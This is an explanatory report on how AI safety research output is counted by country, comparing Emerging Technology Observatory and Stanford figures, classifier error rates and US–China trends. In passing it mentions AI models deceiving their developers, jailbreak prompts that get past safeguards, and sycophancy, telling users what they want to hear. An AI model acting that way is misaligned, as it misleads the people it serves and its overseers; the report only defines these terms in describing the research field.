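# Which countries produce AI safety and alignment research

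## How is a country's share of AI safety research counted?

AI safety research, broadly defined, aims to make AI systems do what people intend with few harmful side effects. It covers robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it), explainability, bias, and alignment (making a system pursue the goals and values its developers or users intend). Universities, companies, nonprofits and government bodies in many countries publish this research, and several groups have tried to count it by country.

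Counts of AI safety research disagree on which country produces the most. One respected count puts the United States well ahead of China, while another puts China at twice the American total. Anyone making such a count has to choose which publications to search, which of them to label as safety work, how to assign a paper to a country, and which years to cover, and the two groups chose differently on nearly all of these.

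The count that puts the United States first comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose public Research Almanac shows article counts by topic, country and organisation. The count that puts China first appears in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly statistical report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). That count covers papers on "responsible AI" (privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety) at six conferences. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, publishes reports on China alone, including *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) and a new edition that its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced in July 2026. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, classifies every paper that three machine-learning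 conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019, and sorts the safety papers by organisation rather than country.

### Publications, labels and years

The Observatory searches the most widely. Its counts draw on the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million scholarly articles. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the corpus combines five commercial and open sources and includes preprints and working papers as well as journal and conference articles. However, the Almanac counts only English-language articles, and the corpus lacks many papers that appear only in journals based in China, because the Observatory and many other organisations outside the country have lost access to the sources that carry them. Both gaps lower China's total by an unknown amount.

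A conference count largely avoids the language problem, since the leading conferences work in English, and reviewers have already filtered the papers. But it misses work published elsewhere, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* acknowledges that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety research. Even a large database can miss company research. When Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared AI companies with universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they found that OpenAlex, an open database that also feeds the Merged Academic Corpus, contained no papers from Anthropic. They had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites. Such gaps lower the American total unless another source fills them.

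Which papers count as safety research depends on the method used to identify them. The Observatory uses a trained statistical classifier. For the AI Index, Stanford HAI searched for keywords such as "red teaming" and "interpretability", had people verify the papers that matched the most ambiguous terms, and used a language model to check the rest. Concordia AI keeps only papers on the most advanced models, which excludes a good deal of safety work on smaller ones. Countries also differ in what they mean by safety.

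Precision and recall describe how well a labelling method works. Precision is the fraction of papers labelled "safety" that are about safety, and recall is the fraction of safety papers that get the label. If a pool contains 100 safety papers and a classifier labels 120 papers "safety", 80 of them correctly, its precision is 80/120, or 67%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%.

Errors of that size don't necessarily change a ranking. If they change every country's total by the same factor, the shares stay the same. Uneven errors can distort the shares. If two countries each produce 100 safety papers, a classifier might find 90 of the first country's papers but only 60 of the second's, perhaps because researchers in the second country favour different topics or vocabulary. The first country would then appear to produce 50% more than the second. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports a single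 precision figure and a single recall figure for its safety classifier, covering all countries together, so those figures don't show whether its errors vary by country.

The choice of years matters because countries' output has grown at very different speeds. If country A publishes 100 safety papers a year for six years while country B publishes 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 and 180, A leads by 600 to 450 over the whole period, but B leads by 180 to 100 in the final year. The six-year total is the better guide to who built up the field, and the final year to who is doing the most now. The Emerging Technology Observatory's current figures pool 2019 to 2024, updated from 2018 to 2023 in its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Stanford HAI's figure, which puts China at twice the American total, covers only 2025, so the two results have no years in common.

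Dates cause smaller problems. Databases take time to add new papers, and the Observatory warns that the most recent two years in its corpus may be materially incomplete. It also files an article under the earliest year that its sources list. A paper posted as a preprint in late 2024 and presented at a conference in 2025 would therefore fall in 2024 for the Observatory and in 2025 for a conference count.

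### From authors to countries

A paper gets its country from the organisations its authors list as their affiliations, not from the authors' nationalities. A Chinese-born researcher at a US university therefore adds to the American total. Because affiliations are recorded for each paper, a career can be split between countries. In an example from the Emerging Technology Observatory's documentation, a professor who moves from Georgetown to Oxford counts for Georgetown on the earlier papers and for Oxford on the later ones. (The notes in the country tables of the Observatory's *AI safety* mention missing "author nationality", but this is loose wording, as the columns count organisations.) This method is suited to showing which countries' institutions support the work, but it is a poor guide to where the researchers come from.

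Multinational companies are harder to place. Concordia AI classifies their teams by where the researchers work. It includes a team at Microsoft Research Asia among China's key safety groups, but leaves ByteDance Research off its chart of those groups' locations because the researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States. Classifying them by headquarters would reverse both decisions. Stanford HAI uses headquarters when it assigns countries to the 100 most-cited AI papers of a year.

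The AI Index lists Hong Kong separately from China. Merging the two would raise China's total, but by less than Hong Kong's full count, because some papers have authors in both places.

Concordia AI's test for inclusion is looser than any of these, requiring only a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". The test works for a report on one country, but it can't be used to calculate China's share of the world's AI safety research because no one has applied an equivalent test to other countries.

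### Full and fractional counting

Many papers have authors in more than one country. Suppose a paper has four authors, three at US universities and one at a Chinese university. Under full counting, every country with at least one author receives credit for a whole paper, so the United States and China each get 1. Under fractional counting, the countries share the credit for one paper. If each author counts equally, the United States gets 0.75 and China gets 0.25.

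Fractional counting takes several forms. Perhaps the most common, according to *Statistical relationships between corresponding authorship, international co-authorship and citation impact* (2020), divides credit equally among the countries, regardless of how many authors each has, which would give each country in the example 0.5. Another gives all the credit to the country of the corresponding author, the person who handles correspondence about the paper. According to the review *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020), the usual choice between "full" and "fractional" counting is too simple for the number of methods in use.

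The counting rule can change the results a good deal. Strauss and colleagues divided credit by author, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of a paper's four authors worked there. This shrank their sample by around two-fifths. In the LessWrong classification, Google DeepMind ranks third, with 42 papers, when each paper is credited to the organisation that presumably led the work, but first, with 107, when any listed affiliation counts.

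Most bibliometric studies use full counting, which is easy to understand and measures how many papers a country took part in. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, prefer fractional counting for many purposes, partly because full counting gives a bonus to whoever collaborates most. One objection is that an equal split among co-authors misrepresents who did the work. They reply that full counting also treats all co-authors alike, which seems right, since it gives each of them full credit instead of a share.

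The choice of counting rule may affect the comparison between the United States and China. *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022) found that, for very highly cited papers in all fields, switching from full to fractional counting lowered the American figure more than the Chinese one. If the same is true of AI safety papers, a fractional version of the Observatory's count would show a somewhat narrower American lead.

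Under full counting, countries' shares can also add up to more than 100%, because a paper with authors in two countries counts once for each country but only once in the total. Suppose that of ten safety papers, four have authors only in the United States, three only in China, and three in both. The United States is credited with seven papers and China with six, so their shares are 70% and 60%, which add up to 130%.

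The Observatory counts this way. Stanford HAI describes the same rule for AI publications in general. It does not state a rule for its responsible AI papers, but its figures suggest that it uses the same one. Its ten leading countries and territories for 2025 add up to 1,811 papers, which is 119% of the 1,521 that the six conferences accepted on the subject.

Missing affiliations, by contrast, lower every country's published share. In the Merged Academic Corpus as a whole, 21% of articles have no author data, and 28% of the organisations have no country attached. An article without an affiliation stays in the world total, but no country gets credit for it. If 200 articles out of 1,000 lack affiliations, and a country has authors on 240 of the other 800, its published share is 24%, although it took part in 30% of the articles with known affiliations. The ranking stays the same if the gaps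 are spread evenly across countries, but they may not be, because the corpus covers few of China's own journals.

### Share, intensity and citations

A country's share measures its weight in the world's safety research. Its intensity measures the weight of safety within its own AI research.

Share = (the country's safety papers ÷ the world's safety papers) × 100%

Intensity = (the country's safety papers ÷ the country's AI papers) × 100%

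The two measures can give opposite results. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes 10,000 safety papers worldwide, with those not shown spread among small producers.

| Country | AI papers | Safety papers | Share | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 5% |
| B | 200,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 1% |
| C | 5,000 | 500 | 5% | 10% |

Country B ranks second in the world by share but last of these three by intensity. It produces a lot of safety research because it produces so much AI research overall. Country C has a very small share of the world's safety research, but an AI paper from there is ten times as likely to be about safety as one from B.

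A contrast like the one between A and B has occurred in practice. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* covered an early study by the Emerging Technology Observatory and reported that 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, against 1% of Chinese ones. The Observatory's later *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data through 2023, also found that safety was a small fraction of AI research in both countries.

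Neither measure reflects whether anyone uses the work, so the Observatory also counts highly cited articles, those among the 10% most cited of their publication year. It compares articles within a single year because older ones have had longer to collect citations. Citations are only a rough sign of influence. Papers with authors in several countries attract more citations on average, as *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) explains, and full counting credits each of those countries with the whole paper. A country whose researchers often work with foreign colleagues will therefore tend to look stronger among highly cited articles than it would if the partners split the credit.

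## How does the largest dataset decide which papers are about AI safety?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) finds AI safety papers by running two statistical classifiers over the Merged Academic Corpus. The first identifies AI research, and the second identifies safety research within it. To start building the safety classifier, staff wrote a definition of AI safety research and labelled a few thousand articles by hand.

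### The articles in the corpus

The corpus's five sources are the Lens, a commercial database; OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large open databases; arXiv, a preprint site; and Papers with Code, a collection of machine-learning articles and related resources. The same article often appears in several of them, so the Observatory removes duplicates before counting. Its software strips out differences in formatting, such as accents and punctuation, then merges two records if they share at least two of four items: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). One of the four is enough if the records also share a year or the authors' surnames. The software also merges records from the same year if their titles and abstracts are almost identical.

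A preprint that gets a new title before a conference will therefore count once, as long as its abstract and authors stay the same. It may count twice if the authors also rewrite the abstract and change the references.

To find an article's countries, the software matches each affiliation to a standard organisation name and, where it can, to an entry in the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research organisations. It takes the country from that entry or, if there is none, the Observatory's own model tries to identify the country. This method may assign papers from multinational companies to the wrong country. The software aims to recognise "Google UK" as a variant of "Google", and if it then takes the country from Google's main entry, a paper written in London could add to the American total.

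The Observatory rebuilt much of this system in 2025. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the new matching software added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and 3 million organisation affiliations. It also corrected existing ones, which lowered some counts. In the same rebuild, the Observatory dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications. It found that the loss was roughly uniform across regions and fields.

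Safety counts from before and after the rebuild are hard to compare. Before it, the Emerging Technology Observatory found American authors on 30% of about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500. The current American count, for 2019 to 2024, is lower, at 11,829, even though American output grew over those years. The loss of Web of Science looks too small to explain the drop, so corrected affiliations probably account for much of it.

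### What counts as safety research

ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". ETO emphasizes real use because a system that does well in the laboratory can still fail outside it.

Besides robustness, explainability, bias and alignment, the definition covers reward specification (giving a system goals that capture what its designers want), monitoring and control of AI systems, testing in the settings where people use the systems, and systems that work alongside people. It leaves out most privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, and studies of AI safety research itself. Public policy research is "less likely" to qualify, even when it discusses AI safety, because it usually aims to change developers' incentives and says little about how to build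 a safer system.

Many of the exclusions turn on whether the work bears directly on how an AI system behaves:

| Usually counts | Usually doesn't count |
|---|---|
| A method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values | An argument that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory |
| Protecting an AI system against malicious inputs | Using AI to detect break-ins on a computer network |
| Keeping a system reliable when its input data change | Making AI systems more accurate or efficient in general |
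| Training users so that a system causes less harm | Predicting that AI will destabilise certain governments |

The Observatory deliberately chose a broad definition to cover many plausible ideas of what safety means. As a result, a paper on how well a car's vision system works in fog can count just as much as one on preventing an advanced model from deceiving its developers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a much narrower definition to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. The safety category covers aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, while robustness and explanation for narrower or already deployed systems go into a separate one. Only 2,182 papers, about 3%, qualified as safety research.

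### How the Observatory built the classifiers

The Observatory built its AI classifier by taking SPECTER, a language model already trained on scientific papers, and training it further on the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers. The labels were the papers' arXiv subject categories, which authors choose and editors check. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) reports 89% precision and 87% recall for this classifier on arXiv papers held back from training.

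No such ready-made labels existed for safety, so the Observatory's staff created their own. They gathered articles on AI in general and recent ones from conferences, workshops and online collections relevant to safety, then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of them and labelled each as safety research or not. To see how consistently people could apply the definition, other researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) labelled 256 of the articles again. The two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. That is only moderate agreement, since two people who each labelled half the articles as safety at random would agree about 50% of the time. Because people using the same definition disagreed this often, no classifier could match everyone's judgement.

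Because labelling enough articles by hand to train a classifier is slow, the Observatory used weak supervision, in which simple rules give articles rough labels and a model learns from those labels. It added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 and split the combined set into 70% for training, 15% for developing the rules and 15% for final validation.

The work produced 83 rules, 69 of which matched particular words, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, place of publication or year. One such rule might label an article as safety research if its abstract contains "adversarial examples". The other 14 rules used groups of articles with similar wording. According to ETO, staff tested candidate rules on the development articles and kept those with a precision of at least 74%.

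On average, about five rules applied to each development article, and rules contradicted one another on roughly a tenth of the articles. Software combined the rules' results into one rough label per article. The Observatory then trained a logistic regression model on these labels. The model gives each feature of an article a weight and adds these up to estimate how likely the article is to be about safety. It can therefore detect signs of safety research that none of the 83 rules mention, if they appear often enough in the training articles.

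### What the error rates mean

On the hand-labelled articles in the validation set, the safety classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. At those rates, about 73 of every 100 articles it flags are safety research, and it misses about 20% of all safety articles, or about 19 for every 100 it flags.

The Observatory also reports F1, which combines the two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 76.3%

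F1 is high only if both rates are high, so it is useful for comparing classifiers that trade one kind of error for the other. For counting papers, it matters more that the two kinds of error partly cancel out. The classifier flags 100 articles where there are really 92, so its total is only about 9% too high, even though more than a quarter of the flagged articles don't belong.

These rates may not hold for the whole corpus. Staff had sought out safety-related articles, so the hand-labelled set probably contained far more of them than a random sample would. Only about 2% of AI articles in the corpus get the safety label, so a small change in how often the classifier wrongly flags other AI articles can have a large effect on its precision. For example, if 200 of 10,000 AI articles are about safety and the classifier finds 160 of them, wrongly flagging 0.5% of the other 9,800 adds 49 errors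 and gives a precision of 77%. Wrongly flagging 1% adds 98 errors and gives a precision of 62%. The Observatory gives no precision figure for a random sample of the articles it flags.

Recall may be lower too, because the AI classifier discards some safety papers before the safety classifier can label them. If 87% of safety papers pass the AI classifier and 79.8% of those pass the safety classifier, the dataset counts 69% of all safety papers. The loss also varies by subject. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) tested an arXiv-trained classifier on papers from 13 leading conferences. The classifier labelled 73% of the papers as AI research overall, but the rate was 90% at a major computer vision conference, 70% at ICML, and 21% at a conference on information retrieval. A country whose safety researchers work mostly on computer vision would probably lose fewer papers at this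 step than one whose researchers work on machine-learning theory.

### When errors change the comparison between countries

Suppose the classifier flags 1,750 American papers and 1,000 Chinese ones, a ratio close to the one in the Observatory's count. Multiplying each number by that country's precision gives the number of flagged papers that are really about safety. The precision rates in this table are hypothetical.

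| US precision | Chinese precision | Real US papers | Real Chinese papers | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 1,278 | 730 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 60% | 1,400 | 600 | 2.33 |
| 60% | 80% | 1,050 | 800 | 1.31 |

The United States stays ahead in all three cases. Differences in precision alone would put China first only if precision were more than 1.75 times as high for Chinese papers as for American ones, for example 90% against 50%. A gap that wide seems unlikely with the same classifier and definition for both countries.

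But recall can add to the effect. Dividing each country's number of real papers by its recall corrects for missed papers. If recall were 85% for American papers and 60% for Chinese ones, the corrected totals for the bottom row of the table would be 1,235 and 1,333, and China would lead. A moderate error of one kind would not remove the American lead, but two in the same direction could reverse it.

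The Emerging Technology Observatory doesn't publish error rates by country, but it releases its safety label for individual papers in OpenAlex and updates the file monthly, so outsiders could estimate precision. If people read 200 randomly chosen flagged papers from each country, they could estimate that country's precision to within about six percentage points. Estimating recall would take much more reading, because the missed papers are scattered among a huge number of AI papers unrelated to safety.

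Research on AI in general gives some reason to worry that errors are uneven across countries. Schoeberl and colleagues applied four methods of finding AI papers to an earlier version of the corpus. The share with American authors was 13% or 14% with every method, while the share with Chinese authors ranged from 35% to 44%. The choice of method can even affect which country comes first. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* compared CSET's figures for highly cited machine-learning papers with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The United States led in CSET's figures, while China led in the institute's. The two groups also used different databases and counting rules, so search methods were only part of the reason.

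### What the count misses in China

An article passes the Observatory's language filter if it has an English title or abstract. Many Chinese journals print English abstracts, so an article written in Chinese can still count if the corpus contains it.

The corpus often leaves out Chinese-language work. CSET's *Counting AI Research* describes how CSET added China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a major database of Chinese publications, to cover such work. That database is no longer among the sources, and the Emerging Technology Observatory says that Chinese policies have made such data difficult to get. It advises against using the Almanac to draw definitive conclusions about China's research output.

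The older corpus gives a rough idea of the language filter's effect on its own. The English-only classifier that Schoeberl and colleagues tested found Chinese authors on 38% of AI papers, while a keyword search that also covered Chinese text found them on 44%. Some of that difference comes from the methods themselves, and both figures are for AI in general. Also, 19% of the papers the classifier found had a Chinese title or abstract in addition to the English text. Such papers would pass the filter today, but many probably came from the Chinese database and were dropped along with it. Losing that source may therefore lower China's total more than the filter does.

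If Chinese researchers publish their best safety work in English, the gap in China's count will be small among highly cited articles and larger in the overall total.

### Does the classifier miss newer topics?

The Observatory introduced its safety label in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, so its rules predate most research on the safety of large language models. In Silva's data, safety papers in the narrow sense rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and well over half of the six-year total came in 2025. The Observatory also counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on language models from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886% over the period.

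CSET researchers Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) write in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that keyword searches "run the risk of going stale". When Schoeberl and colleagues tested a list of AI keywords that CSET had compiled in 2019 and 2020, it matched only half of the papers from leading AI conferences. The list includes "restricted Boltzmann machine", an older kind of neural network, but neither "transformer" nor "language model". Another problem was that the titles and abstracts of technical papers often contain only very specialised terms.

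The safety classifier should work better on newer papers than a plain keyword search would. Words such as "robust", "bias" and "alignment" are still common in safety papers, and the classifier can combine many weak signs. But it can't have learned much from words that were rare in its training articles, such as "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets past an AI model's safeguards) or "sycophancy" (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear). Some of its rules may also have used publication dates, and a rule that worked for articles up to 2023 might not work for later ones. The Observatory's list of major changes to the corpus doesn't include any retraining of the safety classifier. The classifier probably misses some newer work, but no published test on recent papers measures how much.

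Missing recent papers could bias the country comparison in either direction. Chinese safety output has grown much faster than American output, so a larger share of it is recent and at risk of being missed. But the share missed from each country also depends on how much of its recent work is about language models rather than older lines of research, such as robustness in computer vision, which the rules probably handle well.

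CSET already has a method that relies less on fixed vocabulary. To find papers on the development of language models, Aiken and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary. The method had 88% precision and 100% recall on their test sample. ETO's *New features* describes using this method for papers on language models and computer chips, but the safety label still comes from the weakly supervised classifier.

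## Which countries lead in the broadest count?

The United States leads. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 11,829 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, about 75% more than China's 6,772. Every other country has less than half of China's total.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Citations per article |
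|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 32.0 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 25.5 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 26.9 |

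The shares imply a world total of about 56,000 articles. Germany, the United Kingdom and India are within about 260 articles of one another for third place, so errors in labelling papers or matching them to countries could easily change their order.

American output grew more slowly than any other country's in the table. India's grew fastest, to almost sixteen times its 2019 level, but from a very low starting point.

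Citations per article are a poor way to compare these countries. Output has grown faster in China and India than in the United States, so their papers are newer on average and have had less time to be cited. Their averages would therefore be lower even if other researchers valued their papers equally.

### Highly cited articles

The Observatory's count of highly cited articles is a fairer test. It covers the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, about 5,560 in all. The table below also shows the percentage of each country's safety articles that reach this top tenth. For Singapore and South Korea, the table gives only a minimum percentage, because neither is among the ten countries with published totals.

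| Country | Highly cited articles | Share of world total | Percentage of the country's safety articles | Citations per highly cited article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,643 | 30% | 13.9% | 235.3 |
| China | 916 | 16% | 13.5% | 171.8 |
| United Kingdom | 313 | 6% | 12.7% | 188.8 |
| Germany | 264 | 5% | 10.2% | 187.2 |
| Australia | 230 | 4% | 19.4% | 189.5 |
| Canada | 209 | 4% | 14.1% | 187.9 |
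| Singapore | 165 | 3% | over 17% | 226.7 |
| India | 100 | 2% | 4.3% | 161.9 |
| Italy | 100 | 2% | 9.6% | 132.6 |
| South Korea | 99 | 2% | over 10% | 181.9 |

The United States accounts for 21% of all papers in the full count and 30% of the most-cited tenth. China's share also rises, from 12% to 16%. An American safety paper is only slightly more likely than a Chinese one to reach the top tenth, so the United States has more highly cited papers mainly because it has more papers overall.

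Both countries are above the world average, which is 10% by definition, so the articles that lower it must come from other countries, including smaller producers, or have no known country.

American papers in the top tenth do average more citations than Chinese ones, 235 against 172. Some of that gap is again due to age, because the average pools papers from all six years. A few very well-known papers can also raise an average considerably.

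Only 4% of India's safety articles are in the most-cited tenth of papers from the same year, less than half the world rate. Because the comparison is within a single year, the low share can't be explained by Indian papers being newer. So far, India's growth has come mostly from papers that few other researchers cite. Almost one in five Australian papers reaches the top tenth, perhaps partly because full counting favours countries whose researchers often work with foreign colleagues.

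### Why did the American share fall from 40% to 21%?

The Emerging Technology Observatory has published three editions of its AI safety research count. The first, *The state of global AI safety research*, came out in April 2024 and covered 2017 to 2022. The April 2025 edition covered 2018 to 2023, and the 2026 edition covered 2019 to 2024. For the first two editions, the country totals below are estimates, calculated by multiplying each country's published share by the rounded world total.

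| Years | Articles worldwide | US share | Chinese share | US articles | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 12,000 | 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 13,500 | 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 11,829 | 6,772 |

The American share of highly cited articles fell just as steeply, from 58% to 44% to 30%, while China's fell from 20% to 18% to 16%. These changes are very large, given that the oldest and newest editions share four of their six years.

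Faster growth elsewhere explains part of the fall in the American share. If the American count had stayed at 13,500 while the world total rose from 45,000 to 56,000, the share would have dropped from 30% to 24%. But the American count also fell, which lowered the share by another three percentage points.

Missing affiliations, which lower every country's share, probably explain some of the rest. The 2018–2023 edition had about 15,000 more articles than the one before. Going by the published shares, the United States, China and Europe together gained only about 5,700. Other countries are unlikely to have supplied all of the remaining 9,300 or so, because India, Canada, Australia and Japan together have fewer than 6,000 articles in the entire current edition. Thousands of the added articles probably had no known country.

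The current edition has the same problem. The ten leading countries add up to 57% of the world total, even though joint papers count more than once. Accounting for the rest would take another 26 countries that each publish as much as Japan, which is in tenth place. For AI research in general, the ten leading countries add up to about 70%. Safety articles therefore seem to lack a country more often than other AI articles, perhaps because many are preprints, whose database records often omit affiliations. The leading countries' true shares are probably higher than the published ones.

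Gaps of this kind would normally lower China's share too, but it stayed at 12% because China's output was growing fast enough to make up for them.

The most obvious explanation for the drop in the American count itself is the 2025 rebuild of the corpus, which corrected many affiliations. This can be tested by working backwards from the current totals and growth rates, assuming steady growth. The result is about 9,700 American articles for 2017–2022, compared with 12,000 in the edition published at the time, and 10,700 for 2018–2023, compared with 13,500. The older American figures therefore look about a quarter too high. The same method gives Chinese totals much closer to those published, with 3,700 articles compared with 3,600 for the first period and 5,000 compared with 5,400 for the second.

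However, a general correction to American affiliations probably isn't the whole reason, because AI research as a whole shows no such excess. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* found American authors on 18% of about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, or roughly 216,000. Working backwards from the current data gives slightly more, about 232,000. Something seems to have reduced the count of American safety papers in particular. The new matching software may have left many safety preprints without a country, or the set of articles with the safety label may have changed. The Observatory hasn't published a breakdown that would show the cause.

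The fall from 40% to 21% therefore overstates the American decline, and the three editions don't form a reliable series. The ratio of American to Chinese papers fell from 3.3 to 1.7 across the editions, but only from about 2.6 to 1.7 if the current data and the assumption of steady growth are right. That is still a substantial change, though much of the apparent fall comes from revisions to the data. Comparing countries within one edition is safer, and the current edition's growth rates are better evidence of change than shares from different editions.

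### Who was ahead in 2024?

The six-year totals don't show who was publishing the most by 2024, but the published growth rates make a rough estimate possible. If a country's output grew by the same percentage every year, then:

Six-year total = a × (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵)

Here a is the number of articles in 2019, r is the factor by which output grew each year, and r⁵ is the factor for the whole period. China's output grew by 365%, so r⁵ is 4.65 and r is about 1.36, which is growth of 36% a year. The sum in brackets comes to 14.8. Dividing China's 6,772 articles by 14.8 gives about 460 articles in 2019, and multiplying by 4.65 gives about 2,130 in 2024. The same steps for the United States give growth of 11% a year and about 2,500 articles in 2024.

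On this estimate, the American lead was about 18% in 2024, compared with 75% over the six years. But growth may not have been steady, and the estimate depends heavily on its timing. The next table shows the 2024 figures under three assumptions that all fit the published totals and growth rates.

| Country | Same number of articles added each year | Same percentage growth each year | All growth in 2024 |
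|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,460 | 2,500 | 2,950 |
| China | 1,860 | 2,130 | 3,260 |
| India | 730 | 1,020 | 1,770 |
| Germany | 610 | 640 | 840 |
| United Kingdom | 570 | 590 | 750 |

These numbers are illustrative rather than actual counts. The growth is very unlikely to have all come in 2024, but some of it probably came late, since the Emerging Technology Observatory reported an especially big jump in safety research worldwide in 2023. The later the growth came, the closer China was to the United States in 2024, and China may even have been ahead. If both countries had kept up steady growth for one more year, China would have passed the United States in 2025, with about 2,890 articles to 2,770.

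India ranks third in 2024 under all three assumptions, so its lead over Germany and the United Kingdom that year is much more certain than the order of the top two. It ranks fifth in the six-year table.

Actual yearly counts would be better than any of these estimates. The Emerging Technology Observatory's downloadable dataset, *Country AI Activity Metrics*, gives article counts by country, research field and year, and marks which years are still incomplete.

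### How much of each country's AI research is about safety?

The United States leads in AI safety research but not in AI research as a whole. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 459,932 Chinese AI articles from 2019 to 2024 and 261,681 American ones. China also accounts for 33% of highly cited AI articles, compared with 24% for the United States. In the Observatory's edition for 2017 to 2022, the United States still led on that measure, by 36% to 31%.

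A country's intensity is its number of safety articles divided by its number of AI articles. Australia is missing from the table below because it isn't among the ten countries with the most AI articles.

| Country | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in AI articles | Percentage about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 35% | 4.5% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 43% | 3.9% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 43% | 3.4% |
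| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 48% | 3.2% |
| France | 40,424 | 11% | 2.9% |
| Italy | 42,216 | 70% | 2.5% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 14% | 1.6% |
| China | 459,932 | 119% | 1.5% |
| India | 186,797 | 212% | 1.2% |

About 3% of AI articles worldwide are about safety, up from the 2% the Observatory reported in its two earlier editions. An American AI article is three times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety. If Chinese AI articles were about safety as often as American ones, China would have produced about 20,800 safety articles over the period, far more than the United States.

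Compared with the 5% and 1% that Semafor reported for 2017 to 2021, these figures suggest that the gap has narrowed. The comparison is weak, though, because rounding could explain most of the difference and the Observatory rebuilt its data in between.

Growth rates from the current edition are more reliable evidence. China's safety output rose to 4.65 times its 2019 level while its AI output rose to 2.19 times, so the share of its AI papers that were about safety more than doubled. The American share rose by about a quarter. If growth was steady, China's share went from 0.9% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2024, and the United States' from 4.0% to 5.0%.

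India changed even faster. Its AI output roughly tripled while its safety output rose almost sixteenfold. Assuming steady growth, that would raise its intensity from 0.4% to 2.0%.

The corpus lacks many Chinese-language papers, which lowers China's counts of both safety and AI articles. If safety is about as common in the missing papers as in the rest, these losses cancel out in China's intensity but still lower its share. A classifier that recognises safety papers from one country more easily than those from another would distort both measures.

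### Do other counts agree?

Several other studies also put the United States at or near the front, but none is a strong independent check. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*, Azmi's 2025 analysis of papers in the publications database Scopus, found that the strongest co-authorship links were between the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Co-authorship links show who works together, so China's absence from the list doesn't mean that its output is small. The study also covers much less research. Its papers had 3,971 citations in total, whereas the American safety papers in the Observatory's count have about 570,000.

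Another approach is to count articles in clusters of related research instead of articles labelled as safety research. Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco of CSET identified 18 clusters with a high concentration of research on "trustworthy AI", which includes explainability, robustness, fairness and privacy. The clusters contained about 30,000 articles from the previous five years. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2*, the United States and China were the leading producers, and at least one European country was in the top three for 13 of the 18 clusters. India, Australia and Japan were also among the leaders.

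This is a useful check on the safety classifier because the clusters were chosen by a different method. It is less useful as a check on the country totals because the clusters come from the same corpus, so errors in affiliations could affect both results. Counting how often a country reaches the top three also ignores the sizes of the clusters and the gaps between countries.

An earlier study of research clusters, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found the United States ahead in every area of safety it examined, including robustness and interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs). Chinese work on robustness was already growing substantially, well before the latest figures, and the European Union had long been active in interpretability.

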